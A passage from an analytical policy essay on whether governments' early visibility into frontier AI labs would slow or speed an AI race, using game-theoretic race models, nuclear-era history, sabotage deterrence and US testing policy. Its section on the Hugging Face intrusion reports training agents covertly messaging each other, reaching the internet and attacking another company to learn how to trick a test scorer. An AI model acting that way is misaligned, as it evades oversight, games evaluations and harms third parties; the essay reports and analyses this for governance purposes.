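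If the government had had a right to examine the model for 30 days before release, and the release was on 7 April, the review would have started on 8 March, after 12 of the 42 days of internal use. If only a public release counts, and Fable 5 stands in for the Preview, the review would have started on 10 May, after 75 of 105 days.

A review that began with internal use would have avoided both of these gaps. Anthropic was already holding its own review then, so it could have invited officials to join. But the model already existed by that point. If Barnett is right about deletion, a government that wanted to prevent a dangerous model would have needed to know about the training run.

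### If AI speeds up AI research

If the government misses 12 days of a lab's progress, it may not matter much at today's pace. But if AI makes research s times faster, a lab will make as much progress in d unseen days as it would now make in s × d days. The table applies this to the trend of 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Speed of research | Progress in 12 unseen days | Progress in 75 unseen days |
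|---|---|---|
| Today's | 0.5 points | 2.9 points |
| 3 times today's | 1.4 points | 8.6 points |
| 10 times today's | 4.6 points | 29 points |

If AI progress were ten times as fast as it is today, a 12-day gap in officials' knowledge would cover what is now four months of progress. While officials spent 30 days testing one model, the lab would make 300 days' worth of progress, at today's pace, on its successors. A longer review would leave officials further behind unless they could also follow the research.

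Anthropic says Mythos Preview is not an example of such a speedup. *excerpts and notes on mythos model card* quotes the company's view that human research produced the gains it could identify. In the first weeks of internal use, staff had credited the model with major research contributions that did not hold up under scrutiny. Anthropic based its conclusion mostly on interviews with the people involved, and admitted that this was the evidence it could least substantiate in public, because the details were sensitive. Outsiders therefore had to trust the company about whether the model was speeding up research, which determines how much 12 days without outside visibility matter.

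The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, reviewed the wider evidence in *Preparing for AI Research Automation* (2026). Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation of AI research by 2028, while a simple forecast by METR has AI doing more than 99% of the tasks by 2032. Anthropic's benchmarks suggested that progress had sped up with the Mythos models, but Epoch AI's showed no speedup as of August. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 beat Epoch's earlier trend, though a single model cannot establish a new one. IFP also acknowledges that full automation might only keep progress at its present rate.

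### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI's own leaders learned too late what their models were doing. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the trouble to 12 May, when an agent in training left a note for other agents in Artifactory, an internal service for software packages. On 26 May, an agent used the same service to reach the internet. One of OpenAI's teams noticed both activities in May, but the leaders who handled the next alarm did not know how significant those activities were.

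Representative Greg Casar complained in a letter to Sam Altman that OpenAI's security systems had also flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July, and that the company let its evaluations continue each time (Casar, 2026). After the agents' traffic crashed Artifactory on 4 July, OpenAI's security team rebuilt it, accidentally wiping the agents' message board, but the agents had made another by 8 July.

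The agents were working on ExploitGym, a hacking test with 898 tasks, 198 of which OpenAI's models had never solved. About 1,200 agents used the message board, and some 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. The AI safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research found that the agents already had a way to produce answers to the test and mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting those answers. Early accounts had said the agents were looking for the answers themselves. OpenAI says its scorer did not make the check that the agents were worried about, so the attack did not improve their scores.

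Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, using AI tools that sort through security alerts. When it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it had already told law enforcement but did not know whose agents were responsible. The next day OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, wrote to ask whether its data was safe. On 19 July an alert about unusual credential use led OpenAI to investigate, and on 20 July it connected the attack to its own tests. That was nine days after the main attack began and 55 days after an agent first reached the internet.

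Some of these dates are in dispute. Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* relays a Reuters report that the two companies first communicated on 20 July, after Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. OpenAI told Reuters that the report contained inaccuracies but did not specify them.

It is harder to establish when OpenAI told the authorities. The company disclosed its role publicly on 21 July. By 23 July somebody had briefed Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, according to Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026). KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI told Bloomberg it had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, but gives no date. On 31 July the Republican chairman and senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee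 asked for a briefing in a letter published by House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026). Casar noted in September that OpenAI's written answers to Congress named no agency it had informed.

Federal officials could have known about the hack by 16 July, because the victim reported it, but no public evidence suggests that they knew the source before OpenAI did. A stricter deadline for incident reports would not have changed this. A duty to report early warning signs might have alerted officials to the May activity. An embedded evaluator might have seen it too, but OpenAI's own staff saw it and did not raise an effective alarm, so access alone would not have been enough.

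The reporting rules also have gaps for models still in development. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that the European Union's reporting duties begin when a company puts a model on the market, which OpenAI never did with the main model in this attack. OpenAI did report a separate breakout, in which agents took over a German wiki, but outside researchers had already found that one. In the United States, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in September that the White House framework for testing models before release had no guidelines for reporting incidents to the public.

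### Bohr's proposal to tell the Soviet Union

Leaders can also know about a technology years in advance and still choose not to use the time to negotiate. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr joined the British and American atomic bomb project in 1943. In 1944 he urged both governments to tell the Soviet Union that the project existed, without giving away technical details, and to open talks on international control before the bomb was ready. Bohr thought an offer made afterwards would look like a threat and that an arms race would follow.

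Bohr met Winston Churchill on 16 May 1944, 14 months before the first atomic test, and the meeting went badly. Franklin Roosevelt was much friendlier when they met in August and gave Bohr the impression that he agreed. But in September, Roosevelt and Churchill signed a note at Hyde Park, New York, that rejected telling the world about the project and called for inquiries to make sure Bohr leaked nothing to the Russians. Churchill wrote privately that Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes".

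The secrecy around the atomic bomb project achieved less than its leaders hoped, because Soviet spies had been reporting on it since 1941. President Truman first told Stalin about a powerful new weapon on 24 July 1945, eight days after the first test, and did not say it was atomic. In June 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy through the United Nations, but it would keep its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union refused and tested its own bomb in August 1949.

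Bohr had warned about this sequence, but that does not prove that telling Stalin about the bomb project in 1944 would have prevented it. Stalin had already started a small bomb programme and had strong reasons to want the weapon whatever his allies told him. Telling him would have revealed little, since he already knew most of it, and might have made the later offer look more sincere, but the evidence does not support a much stronger claim.

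Churchill and Roosevelt had the kind of early knowledge that advocates of visibility want governments to have. They had time to bargain, an expert who explained the danger, and a rival who was still an ally, but they chose to protect their lead. The episode fits the claim that a late offer is harder to accept, but it is also a strong reason to doubt that leaders who know early will make an early offer.

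### The Collingridge dilemma

A critic could argue that Bohr's failure was typical. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, it is easy to change, but nobody can foresee which changes it needs. By the time its harms are obvious, people have built so much around it that changing it is slow and expensive. On this view, early evidence from inside AI labs would be too weak to persuade a government to slow development, and strong evidence would arrive after companies had spent the money and armed forces had adopted the models.

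OpenAI's warning signs fit this pattern. Messages between agents in May looked like a technical nuisance. The evidence that persuaded the company to delay its largest reinforcement learning runs came after its models had attacked another company.

But weak evidence can add up. Suppose officials think there is a 5% chance that a lab's research is becoming seriously dangerous, and will act once they think it is more likely than not. Each warning sign is three times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. The odds start at 1 to 19 and triple with each sign, so the probability rises to 14% after one sign, 32% after two, and 59% after three. A government that has watched from the beginning would act on the third sign, while one that saw only that sign would put the chance at 14% and wait.

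The calculation assumes that the signs are independent and that officials keep track of them, which OpenAI's own staff failed to do. Early visibility therefore eases the dilemma, provided the signs arrive faster than the commitments build up. It would not have swayed Churchill, who already had evidence that the bomb would work.

### What to build in advance

The other reply to the dilemma is that governments can prepare without first agreeing that the danger is real. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock propose that governments avoid heavy regulation for now while they build the ability to regulate later. They want governments to require reports from developers, protect whistleblowers, share information with close allies, test models before release, set voluntary standards for protecting model weights, and write legal definitions that officials can update quickly. They expect taxpayers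 to bear nearly all of the cost and companies very little.

IFP wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year, and has previously proposed a staff of 184. Some CAISI staff would work inside frontier developers, where they could follow major research projects and internal deployments. CAISI would have a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet official. IFP also wants intelligence agencies to put more effort into tracking Chinese AI development, and a consortium of CAISI and industry to build verification tools and a fully verifiable data centre.

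CAISI's $84 million a year would be very little compared with what developers spend. It would be 1.3% of the $6.4 billion that Epoch AI estimates as the cost of Huawei's data centre at Horinger. Over five years, CAISI would cost $420 million. If there were only a one in a hundred chance of needing its help in an emergency during that time, and that help would prevent $42 billion of damage, the expected savings would cover the cost, even without counting CAISI's everyday work.

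IFP calls the $84 million budget a minimum, because managing a response to automated AI research would probably cost much more. The budget also doesn't account for the risks of placing government staff inside every lab. The staff would know secrets from all the labs, which would make them a target for spies. Officials could also misuse what they learned, and the order against Fable 5 is a reason to take that risk seriously.

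IFP would also leave a gap in what the government can see. It wants companies to publish figures on how much of their research AI does, but opposes a law requiring this. A company whose research was speeding up dramatically would have good commercial reasons not to disclose it, and officials would then depend on CAISI's staff inside the lab. Legal duties would instead cover risk management and incidents. IFP favours the reporting rules in the AI Incident Reporting Act, a June 2026 bill that would require reports on internal models that can, unprompted, substantially accelerate AI research. Such a rule would cover a model like Mythos Preview before release, if the model had that ability.

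IFP wants CAISI to write guidelines now, with companies' help, on which levels of automated research would pose an unacceptable risk, so that the response to an emergency isn't improvised. If a lab crossed one of these thresholds, the government and companies would consider moving staff and chips from automated research to safety work, defences or products for customers. Agreeing on the thresholds in advance would make it harder to explain away the evidence later, when more money depended on the answer. But nobody would have to follow the guidelines strictly, and if a lab crossed a threshold, the government would only have to consider acting.

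## Whether knowledge of a rival's progress slows or speeds a race

Governments may need to know what developers have built before they can slow development, but they may prefer to use that knowledge to win the race. Officials who see a powerful model early can negotiate over it or spend heavily on a better one. Their choice depends partly on what they believe about their rivals.

### The security dilemma

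In a security dilemma, steps that one state takes for its own safety make others feel less safe and lead them to respond in kind, even if no state wants a conflict. Suppose American officials learn from embedded evaluators that their companies are a year ahead of anyone in China. They may decide that they can safely slow down, or they may decide to protect the lead by restricting chip exports, putting the labs' work under military secrecy and giving the best models to the armed forces. Chinese officials would see those steps but not the reasons for them, and would have good grounds to speed up. If the Americans instead learn that China is only a month behind, they will see speeding up as self-defence.

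Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count planes or missiles, so two governments may disagree about who is ahead and both may fear that they are falling behind. They doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They also note that the United States has repeatedly loosened its own chip controls, for example by letting Nvidia's H200 chips go to China under certain conditions, which would be odd for a state in an all-out race (though it tightened some controls again in November). They worry that China may start racing if it comes to believe that the United States already is. Much of the lobbying in America for treating AI as a race comes from technology companies, which have inside knowledge and an interest in exaggerating the foreign threat. These companies would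 find it harder to mislead a government that could observe Chinese labs for itself.

A small example shows when good news about a rival would lead to restraint. Suppose a state values the outcome at 10 if both sides slow down, 8 if it races while the rival slows, 4 if both race, and 0 if it slows while the rival races. If q is the chance that the rival slows, then slowing is worth 10q and racing is worth

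8q + 4(1 − q) = 4 + 4q.

A government does better by slowing only if q, the chance that its rival also slows, is above two thirds. If it puts q at one half, it will race, even though it would prefer that both sides slow. If inspectors convince it that q is 0.9, its expected payoff is 9 from slowing and 7.6 from racing, so it slows.

Now suppose that racing alone is worth 12 instead of 8, because the winner would dominate the world. Racing is then worth 4 + 8q, which is more than 10q whatever the rival does. Learning that the rival has slowed would not change the decision to race, and only an agreement with penalties for cheating could help. Game theorists call the first situation an assurance game, and the second is the prisoner's dilemma that Axios saw among developers. Better knowledge of a rival can end a race that both sides entered out of fear, but it is much less likely to end one that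 either side entered to win. Trump's talk of winning sounds more like the second situation.

### A race between two teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, built a mathematical model in which knowledge makes a race more dangerous. Two or more teams compete to build a very powerful AI. Each team has a randomly assigned capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

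A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, both know both capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can overtake it only by dropping to a safety level just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth almost s − Δ to the laggard. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. The laggard therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

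(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, which means s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without tempting the laggard, so it chooses a safety level of s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead and e is the level of enmity, or complete safety if Δ/e is more than 1. At full enmity (e = 1), a leader that is ahead by 0.6 chooses safety of 0.6, and the chance of disaster is 40%. If it is ahead by only 0.1, the chance is 90%.

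If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and e = 1, the gap between two of them averages 1/3. Average safety is then also 1/3, and the average chance of disaster is 2/3.

If neither team knows any capability, even its own, both choose the same safety s and each wins half the time. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε, which adds ε × s to its expected payoff. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, a disaster is more likely by ε, which reduces that payoff by ε/2. The gain and loss balance when s = 1/2, so the chance of disaster is 1/2. Knowledge therefore raises the chance of disaster from 1/2 to 2/3.

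The general formulas in *Racing to the precipice* confirm both figures. They also give a 2/3 chance of disaster when each team knows its own capability but not its rival's, which is the most realistic starting point because a lab can test its own models. The whole increase from 1/2 to 2/3 therefore comes from teams learning their own capability, and learning the rival's as well adds nothing to the average risk.

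The table gives the chance of disaster with two teams for other values. With a wider range of capability, skill matters more and cutting corners matters less.

| Range of capability | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0 to 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

When enmity falls to one half, learning about the rival reduces the risk from 56% to 42%. A weak team that cannot see its rival cuts corners in case the rival is weak too, while a team that knows it is comfortably ahead takes full precautions. Armstrong and colleagues overstate their result when they write in their abstract that the danger rises the more teams know. They later acknowledge that public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low.

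The number of competitors can matter more than what they know. In a modelled race between five teams, with capabilities ranging from 0 to 1 and full enmity, the chance of disaster is 80% if no team knows any team's capability and 83% if all capabilities are known to every team.

The teams in this model also cannot make agreements. Armstrong and colleagues add in a footnote that secrecy can hinder the trust an agreement needs. Advocates of visibility want governments to see inside labs mainly so that governments can reach and check agreements. The model therefore leaves out most of the benefit these advocates expect.

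### Competitors and regulators

Each team in the model uses what it learns to try to win. Neither could safely be the first to choose s = 1, but a regulator with authority over both teams would not be competing and could order both to choose it. The leader would still finish first, because both scores would fall to the same extent, and the chance of disaster would drop to zero. At full enmity, the leader's expected payoff would rise from Δ to 1, and the laggard's would stay at 0.

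To enforce such an order, the regulator would have to see each team's precautions. In the model, it would not need to know the teams' capabilities, because full precautions (s = 1) are always safe. In practice, it would need to know them, because precautions that suffice for a weak AI system may be useless for a strong one. It would also have to keep what it learned about each team secret from the other, or the teams would be back in the race with public knowledge.

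A national government regulates its own companies and competes with foreign states. If CAISI learns how far OpenAI and Anthropic have got, the government could in principle hold both to the same precautions, given a law that allowed it. If an American intelligence agency learns how far a Chinese lab has got, nobody has authority over both sides, so the knowledge has the same effect as it does between the two teams. The same report may serve both regulation and competition. If an evaluation shows that an American model is exceptionally good at hacking, a safety official can use it to argue for more precautions, and a general can use it to judge what the model could do to China.

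### When a small lead is not decisive

In the 2013 model the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. If one state's score is higher by d, its chance of winning is

1 / (1 + exp(−m × d)).

The parameter m is the decisiveness of the race. At m = 0, each state is equally likely to win, and as m grows, the result approaches that of the earlier model. A state with a lead of 0.1 wins 55% of the time at m = 2, 65% at m = 6 and 88% at m = 20.

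States compete less when they discover they are far apart, but cut corners to get ahead when they discover they are close. In a simulation with high enmity (0.9) and capabilities between 0 and 1.44, public knowledge was safer than private knowledge when m was below about 6, and more dangerous when it was above. Complete ignorance was always at least as safe as private knowledge, but no government could keep labs from knowing how good their own models are.

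Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low early in a technology's development, when nobody knows which ideas will work, and high near the end. If so, learning about a rival's progress is most likely to slow states down early on, while states that first learn of it near the end may only find a reason to speed up. This supports early visibility more than visibility at any stage.

It is unclear which stage AI has reached. In 2023 Emery-Xu and colleagues warned against hype about rapid progress because experts thought human-level AI was decades away. Forecasts are much shorter now, and if automated AI research lets a lab turn a lead of a few weeks into one that nobody can close, learning that a rival is close will be dangerous. So far, though, the leading labs have kept overtaking one another, which suggests that a small lead does not yet have much effect on who wins.

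The basic version of the model also counts only disasters that the winner causes. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's work cause disasters too, states invested less in safety, whatever they knew about each other. That version is closer to AI, where the second-place lab can lose control of a model as easily as the leader.

Their best historical example of knowledge speeding up a close race is Sputnik. President Eisenhower had not made speed a high priority in the American satellite programme. After the Soviet Union launched its satellite in October 1957, the United States rushed to follow, with a failed launch in December and a successful one at the end of January. They contrast this with South Africa, which built six nuclear weapons between 1979 and 1990 in such secrecy that its rivals did not respond with programmes of their own. South Africa is a weaker example because it was decades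 behind the superpowers, yet they class it as close behind a capable leader.

In other models, the outcome depends on the gap between rivals. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that a very hostile laggard that is capable enough to threaten the leader may use a risky technology before learning how to make it safe. *The IAEA Solution* considers a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When being ahead is very valuable, whether the pact can prevent a race depends on the size of the gap. Two governments that misjudge the gap could therefore miss a deal that would suit both.

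### Whether an informed government would race

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects that the US government will try to win the race once it understands what is coming. In *IV. The Project*, part of his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he predicts that frightening demonstrations, such as an AI hacking critical systems, will persuade scientists, executives and officials that artificial general intelligence is close. He expects the government to start a project like the Manhattan Project by 2027 or 2028, with the leading labs merging into it more or less voluntarily and Congress spending trillions of dollars on chips and power. He presents this mainly as a forecast, though he also thinks it is the only sane course.

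He does see room for caution within the race. Situational Awareness also argues that a lead of one or two years would give the United States a reasonable margin to make superintelligence safe, while a lead of one or two months would leave none. Washington could use part of a long lead to work on safety, then build an international regime from a position of strength. On this view, a government that knows it is well ahead may eventually slow down, but it must first gain that lead.

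Rendall and colleagues object that the plan works only if China neither starts a preventive war nor resists American terms afterwards, and if the American government cares about safety once it has won. *An AI Manhattan Project Is Not Inevitable* disputes the forecast itself, arguing that if AI is a general input to thousands of products, governments can keep particular military uses secret without taking over the whole industry, as they do with most military technologies. In December 2026 the American labs were still separate private companies, but Aschenbrenner's deadline had not yet passed.

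The origins of the Manhattan Project support part of the forecast. Albert Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt in 1939 led to a committee that gave the physicist Enrico Fermi $6,000 for research. The full-scale effort began only in December 1941, after British scientists had concluded that a bomb would work and the Americans had taken months to absorb their report. Credible technical evidence started the race after a general warning had achieved little, and visibility into AI labs would give officials similar evidence.

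Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, used to think that announcing AI milestones would make rivals race harder. He now thinks rivals will race about as hard as they can anyway, and the Chinese government will find out what American labs are doing even if the American public does not. He points out that the Manhattan Project stayed secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. If Kokotajlo is right, secrecy mostly hides progress from the people who might demand restraint, and disclosure would do little to speed up rivals.

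Chip shortages give Kokotajlo's claim some support. Epoch AI's low estimate of Huawei's output in 2028 suggests that China could not go much faster just because its leaders became more alarmed, though they could still move chips from customers to research or drop precautions. But Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence, which is hard to reconcile with Kokotajlo's claim. American labs could also have gone faster, since OpenAI and Anthropic both announced in September that they were slowing some of their development.

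The effect on a race also depends on what governments disclose. A rival would learn little about how to copy a lab's research speedup from a measure of its size. With access to the lab's model, a rival could distill it, and details of a new method could save the rival months of failed experiments. Even news that a method works may help a lab raise money to pursue it. Disclosing only to the government avoids some of these problems, as long as the government keeps the secret and does not itself want to race.

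### Alsos and the German bomb

Ignorance of a rival's progress can drive a race just as knowledge of it can. According to the Nuclear Museum, Germany had decided by the end of 1942 that an atomic bomb project was unlikely to succeed, and it never turned its research into a large industrial programme. The leaders of the Manhattan Project did not know this, and they still feared that Werner Heisenberg, one of the best physicists in the world, would build a bomb for Germany first. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, sent a team called the Alsos mission to Europe to find out how far the Germans had got.

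In November 1944, eight months before the first American test, the Alsos mission found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany had no bomb and was far behind even in reactor research. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific head, later wrote about this in a passage quoted in the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*.

The Manhattan Project did not slow down. Goudsmit recalled telling an army officer how wonderful it was that the United States would not have to use its own bomb, and the officer replied that if the country had such a weapon, it would use it. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos at the end of 1944 after learning that Germany had given up on building a bomb, and he is the only scientist known to have left for that reason. The United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, three months after Germany surrendered.

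People who doubt that knowledge of a rival's progress leads to restraint can fairly cite this case. Germany, the rival that had justified the race, turned out not to be racing, and the American project continued anyway. But the news came late. By November 1944 the factories were built and most of the money was spent, the war with Japan was still under way, and some American officials were already thinking about the Soviet Union. It would have been much easier to stop if Groves had learned the truth at the end of 1942, when construction had barely begun. Einstein told *Newsweek* in 1947 that if he had known the Germans would fail, "I would have done nothing for the bomb."

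American intelligence then made the opposite mistake about the Soviet Union. In a University of Maryland dissertation, Houghton describes a consensus among American experts and officials that no Soviet bomb was likely before 1953. The Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. Five months later President Truman ordered work to continue on the far more powerful hydrogen bomb. The United States had stayed relatively relaxed because it didn't know how close the Soviet Union was to a bomb, and learning that its rival had caught up made it speed up, much as the race models predict.

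### The missile gap

In the late 1950s the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". Emery-Xu and colleagues recount that the US Air Force privately believed the Soviet Union could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on closing this "missile gap".

The missile gap was in America's favour. The United States recovered its first satellite photographs of Soviet territory in August 1960, and by September 1961 its intelligence agencies had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the United States actually had 40 missiles in 1961 and the Soviet Union had 4. They conclude that the Soviet Union might have prevented a dangerous build-up by credibly revealing its weakness.

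The US buildup that followed counts against that conclusion. By 1965, by their figures, the United States had more than 1,000 missiles, at least 25 times as many as when it learned that it was ahead. Knowing this may have limited the buildup, since the Air Force had wanted about 3,000 of the new Minuteman missiles and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara settled on 1,000. But plans, contracts and promises to Congress remained in place even after the United States learned that the threat that had prompted them was imaginary.

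The Soviet Union also reacted to what the Americans now knew. In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, McNamara's deputy, publicly described America's nuclear superiority, and Moscow learned from this that its bluff had failed. A year later Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba. Many historians think he did so partly to make up for his shortage of missiles that could reach the United States from Soviet territory. This is an example of the security dilemma, since American officials disclosed their lead to reassure their allies and deter their rival, and the rival took a greater risk.

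Satellites helped the United States and the Soviet Union limit their missiles in 1972, but by then the Soviet Union had caught up in numbers. The race models predict nearly the opposite, with a long lead making the leader careful and a close race making both sides reckless. One reason for the difference may be that the race in the models ends when someone builds the technology, while a country can always build more missiles. AI has elements of both, since a state may hope to reach superintelligence first but can also keep buying chips and improving its AI models for as long as its rival does. The United States might therefore use a big lead to work on safety, as Aschenbrenner hopes, or it might just extend its lead.

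### Deterrence by sabotage

Knowledge of a rival's progress might also slow a race by making states fear attack. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They argue that a great power would sabotage a rival's project before it produced an AI that could dominate that power or escape everyone's control. If every state expects this, none has much to gain from pursuing superintelligence alone. Hendrycks and his coauthors think militaries want the very capabilities a moratorium would halt, so their strategy relies on threats instead of goodwill.

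The attacks would start with covert sabotage, then escalate to open cyberattacks and finally to missile strikes on data centres. A state could also use the threat of attack to demand inspections of whatever it could not see. One trigger Hendrycks has suggested is thousands of AIs doing AI research with no human involvement. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that this kind of deterrence would slow both sides, whereas a race speeds both up.

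Restraint based on the threat of sabotage works only if each state can see enough of its rival's progress to know when to attack. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), stability depends only on visibility and the ability to sabotage. Visibility is therefore a prerequisite for this kind of restraint too, but states would use it to choose targets as well as to check promises.

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that governments could see enough of a rival's progress. Arnold argues that chips and data centres are poor guides to it, because a better algorithm can matter as much. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 surprised senior American officials in January 2025, although they were already watching China's AI industry. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and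 mistakenly attack, or it might miss a new method altogether. Research spread over many labs is also harder to follow.

The Allies made something like the first mistake during the Second World War. In February 1943 Norwegian commandos blew up equipment at the Vemork plant, which supplied heavy water to German nuclear researchers. A year later saboteurs sank a ferry carrying the remaining supply, killing 14 Norwegian civilians. Germany had already decided that a bomb was unlikely to succeed. The Allies were already at war with Germany, so they risked little by attacking a weak programme, but a mistaken attack on a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons could start a war.

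David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute warns in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that automated research might go too fast for a rival to identify it and respond. It could also begin so gradually, with AI doing a little more of the work each month, that no single step would justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that most projections allow months or years between full automation and superintelligence. If spies need two months to confirm what is happening, a rival would have ten months to respond to a process that takes a year, but a six-week process would be over before the spies reported it.

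Abecassis also finds the plan circular. A state is supposed to gain transparency by threatening sabotage, but it needs transparency to know when the threat applies. States can partly avoid this problem by starting with ordinary spying and demanding more access as they grow more worried. But their threats would then be least reliable at the start, when each side knew least.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they think this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without their plan. They also deny that deterrence needs an exact trigger. The United States has never specified which cyberattack on its infrastructure would bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down its power grid. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney are less confident. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, they list unclear red lines and limited visibility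 among the features that set AI apart from nuclear weapons. A grid failure is also obvious when it happens, whereas a state might be unable to tell whether a rival had automated its research, and that doubt is a much bigger problem for deterrence than vagueness about the response.

Spying can itself speed up the race, because an agent who can tell how close a lab is to superintelligence can probably also steal some of its methods. Soviet spying is thought to have brought the first Soviet atomic bomb forward by a year or two. But a lab that protects itself against theft also becomes harder to watch and sabotage. Aschenbrenner wants American labs to use isolated data centres and constant monitoring of staff to keep China out. If they succeeded, the situation Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum fear would arise, in which covert sabotage no longer works and only missile strikes remain. Hendrycks and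 Khoja therefore want states to avoid hardening their projects in ways that look like a drastic escalation, which amounts to asking each to stay somewhat vulnerable to its rival.

Sabotage may also delay a project rather than stop it. Abecassis notes that a developer can restore a damaged model from a saved version, and that Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear programme, probably damaged only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the AI war games he has attended, American and Chinese players often secretly sabotaged each other's projects, and both sides continued to make progress at a slower pace without any agreement between them.

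Abecassis would put the trigger much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Rivals could see either far more easily than a change in how a lab does its research, and satellites already show much of this activity. But most large data centres also serve ordinary customers, so a state that adopted this trigger would be threatening to attack facilities on the basis of their size alone.

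## What governments have done with early access to AI models

American officials have had some early knowledge of frontier AI models since 2023, and their decisions are the most direct evidence of how governments use it. Critics predict that officials will use it to compete with other states, buy better tools and choose who gets access. Nearly all the public evidence comes from the United States, where most frontier developers are based. The EU's AI Office could not enforce its rules on these models until August 2026, and China has published little about what its officials see.

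### The 2023 reporting order

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, gave the federal government its earliest view of AI development. It required any company that was training a model with more than 10^26 operations, or planned to, to report to the Commerce Department its training plans, how it protected the model's weights from theft, and the results of tests that tried to make the model do something dangerous. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power.

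Officials could therefore learn of a large training run before it began. But the reporting duty lasted less than 15 months, and developers trained few if any models above the threshold in that time. The Biden administration did not announce any decision to slow or block a model based on the reports. The Commerce Department proposed a quarterly reporting rule in September 2024 but never finalized it.

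President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that he had campaigned against it as a dangerous order that "hinders AI Innovation". The new administration gave up information about unreleased models because it saw the reporting duty as a burden on American companies.

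### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

Voluntary testing of AI models continued after the change of president. The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute inside the Commerce Department, and Anthropic and OpenAI have let it test models before release since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank. In late 2024, the US institute and its British counterpart jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet shortly before release. Both models went on sale, and the institutes published their findings. Many of the other leading labs joined Anthropic and OpenAI in allowing such tests in May 2026.

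In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, and complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. CAISI would still test American models for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and chemistry. It would also compare them with foreign models, look for security flaws and foreign influence in those models, and oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American companies.

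CAISI published its first large comparison at the end of September 2025, testing three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and four American models on 19 benchmarks. The best American models did better on almost all of them, with the largest gaps in software engineering and hacking. DeepSeek's models were also much easier to misuse. When testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Lutnick presented the results as proof of American dominance and a warning against relying on foreign AI. CAISI later tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from another Chinese developer, Moonshot AI.

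DeepSeek and Moonshot had already published the weights of these models, so CAISI could test them without permission, but it learned nothing about models the companies had not released. The tests could still help negotiators, who need to know roughly how capable each side's models are before they discuss a limit, but Lutnick used the results to promote American products.

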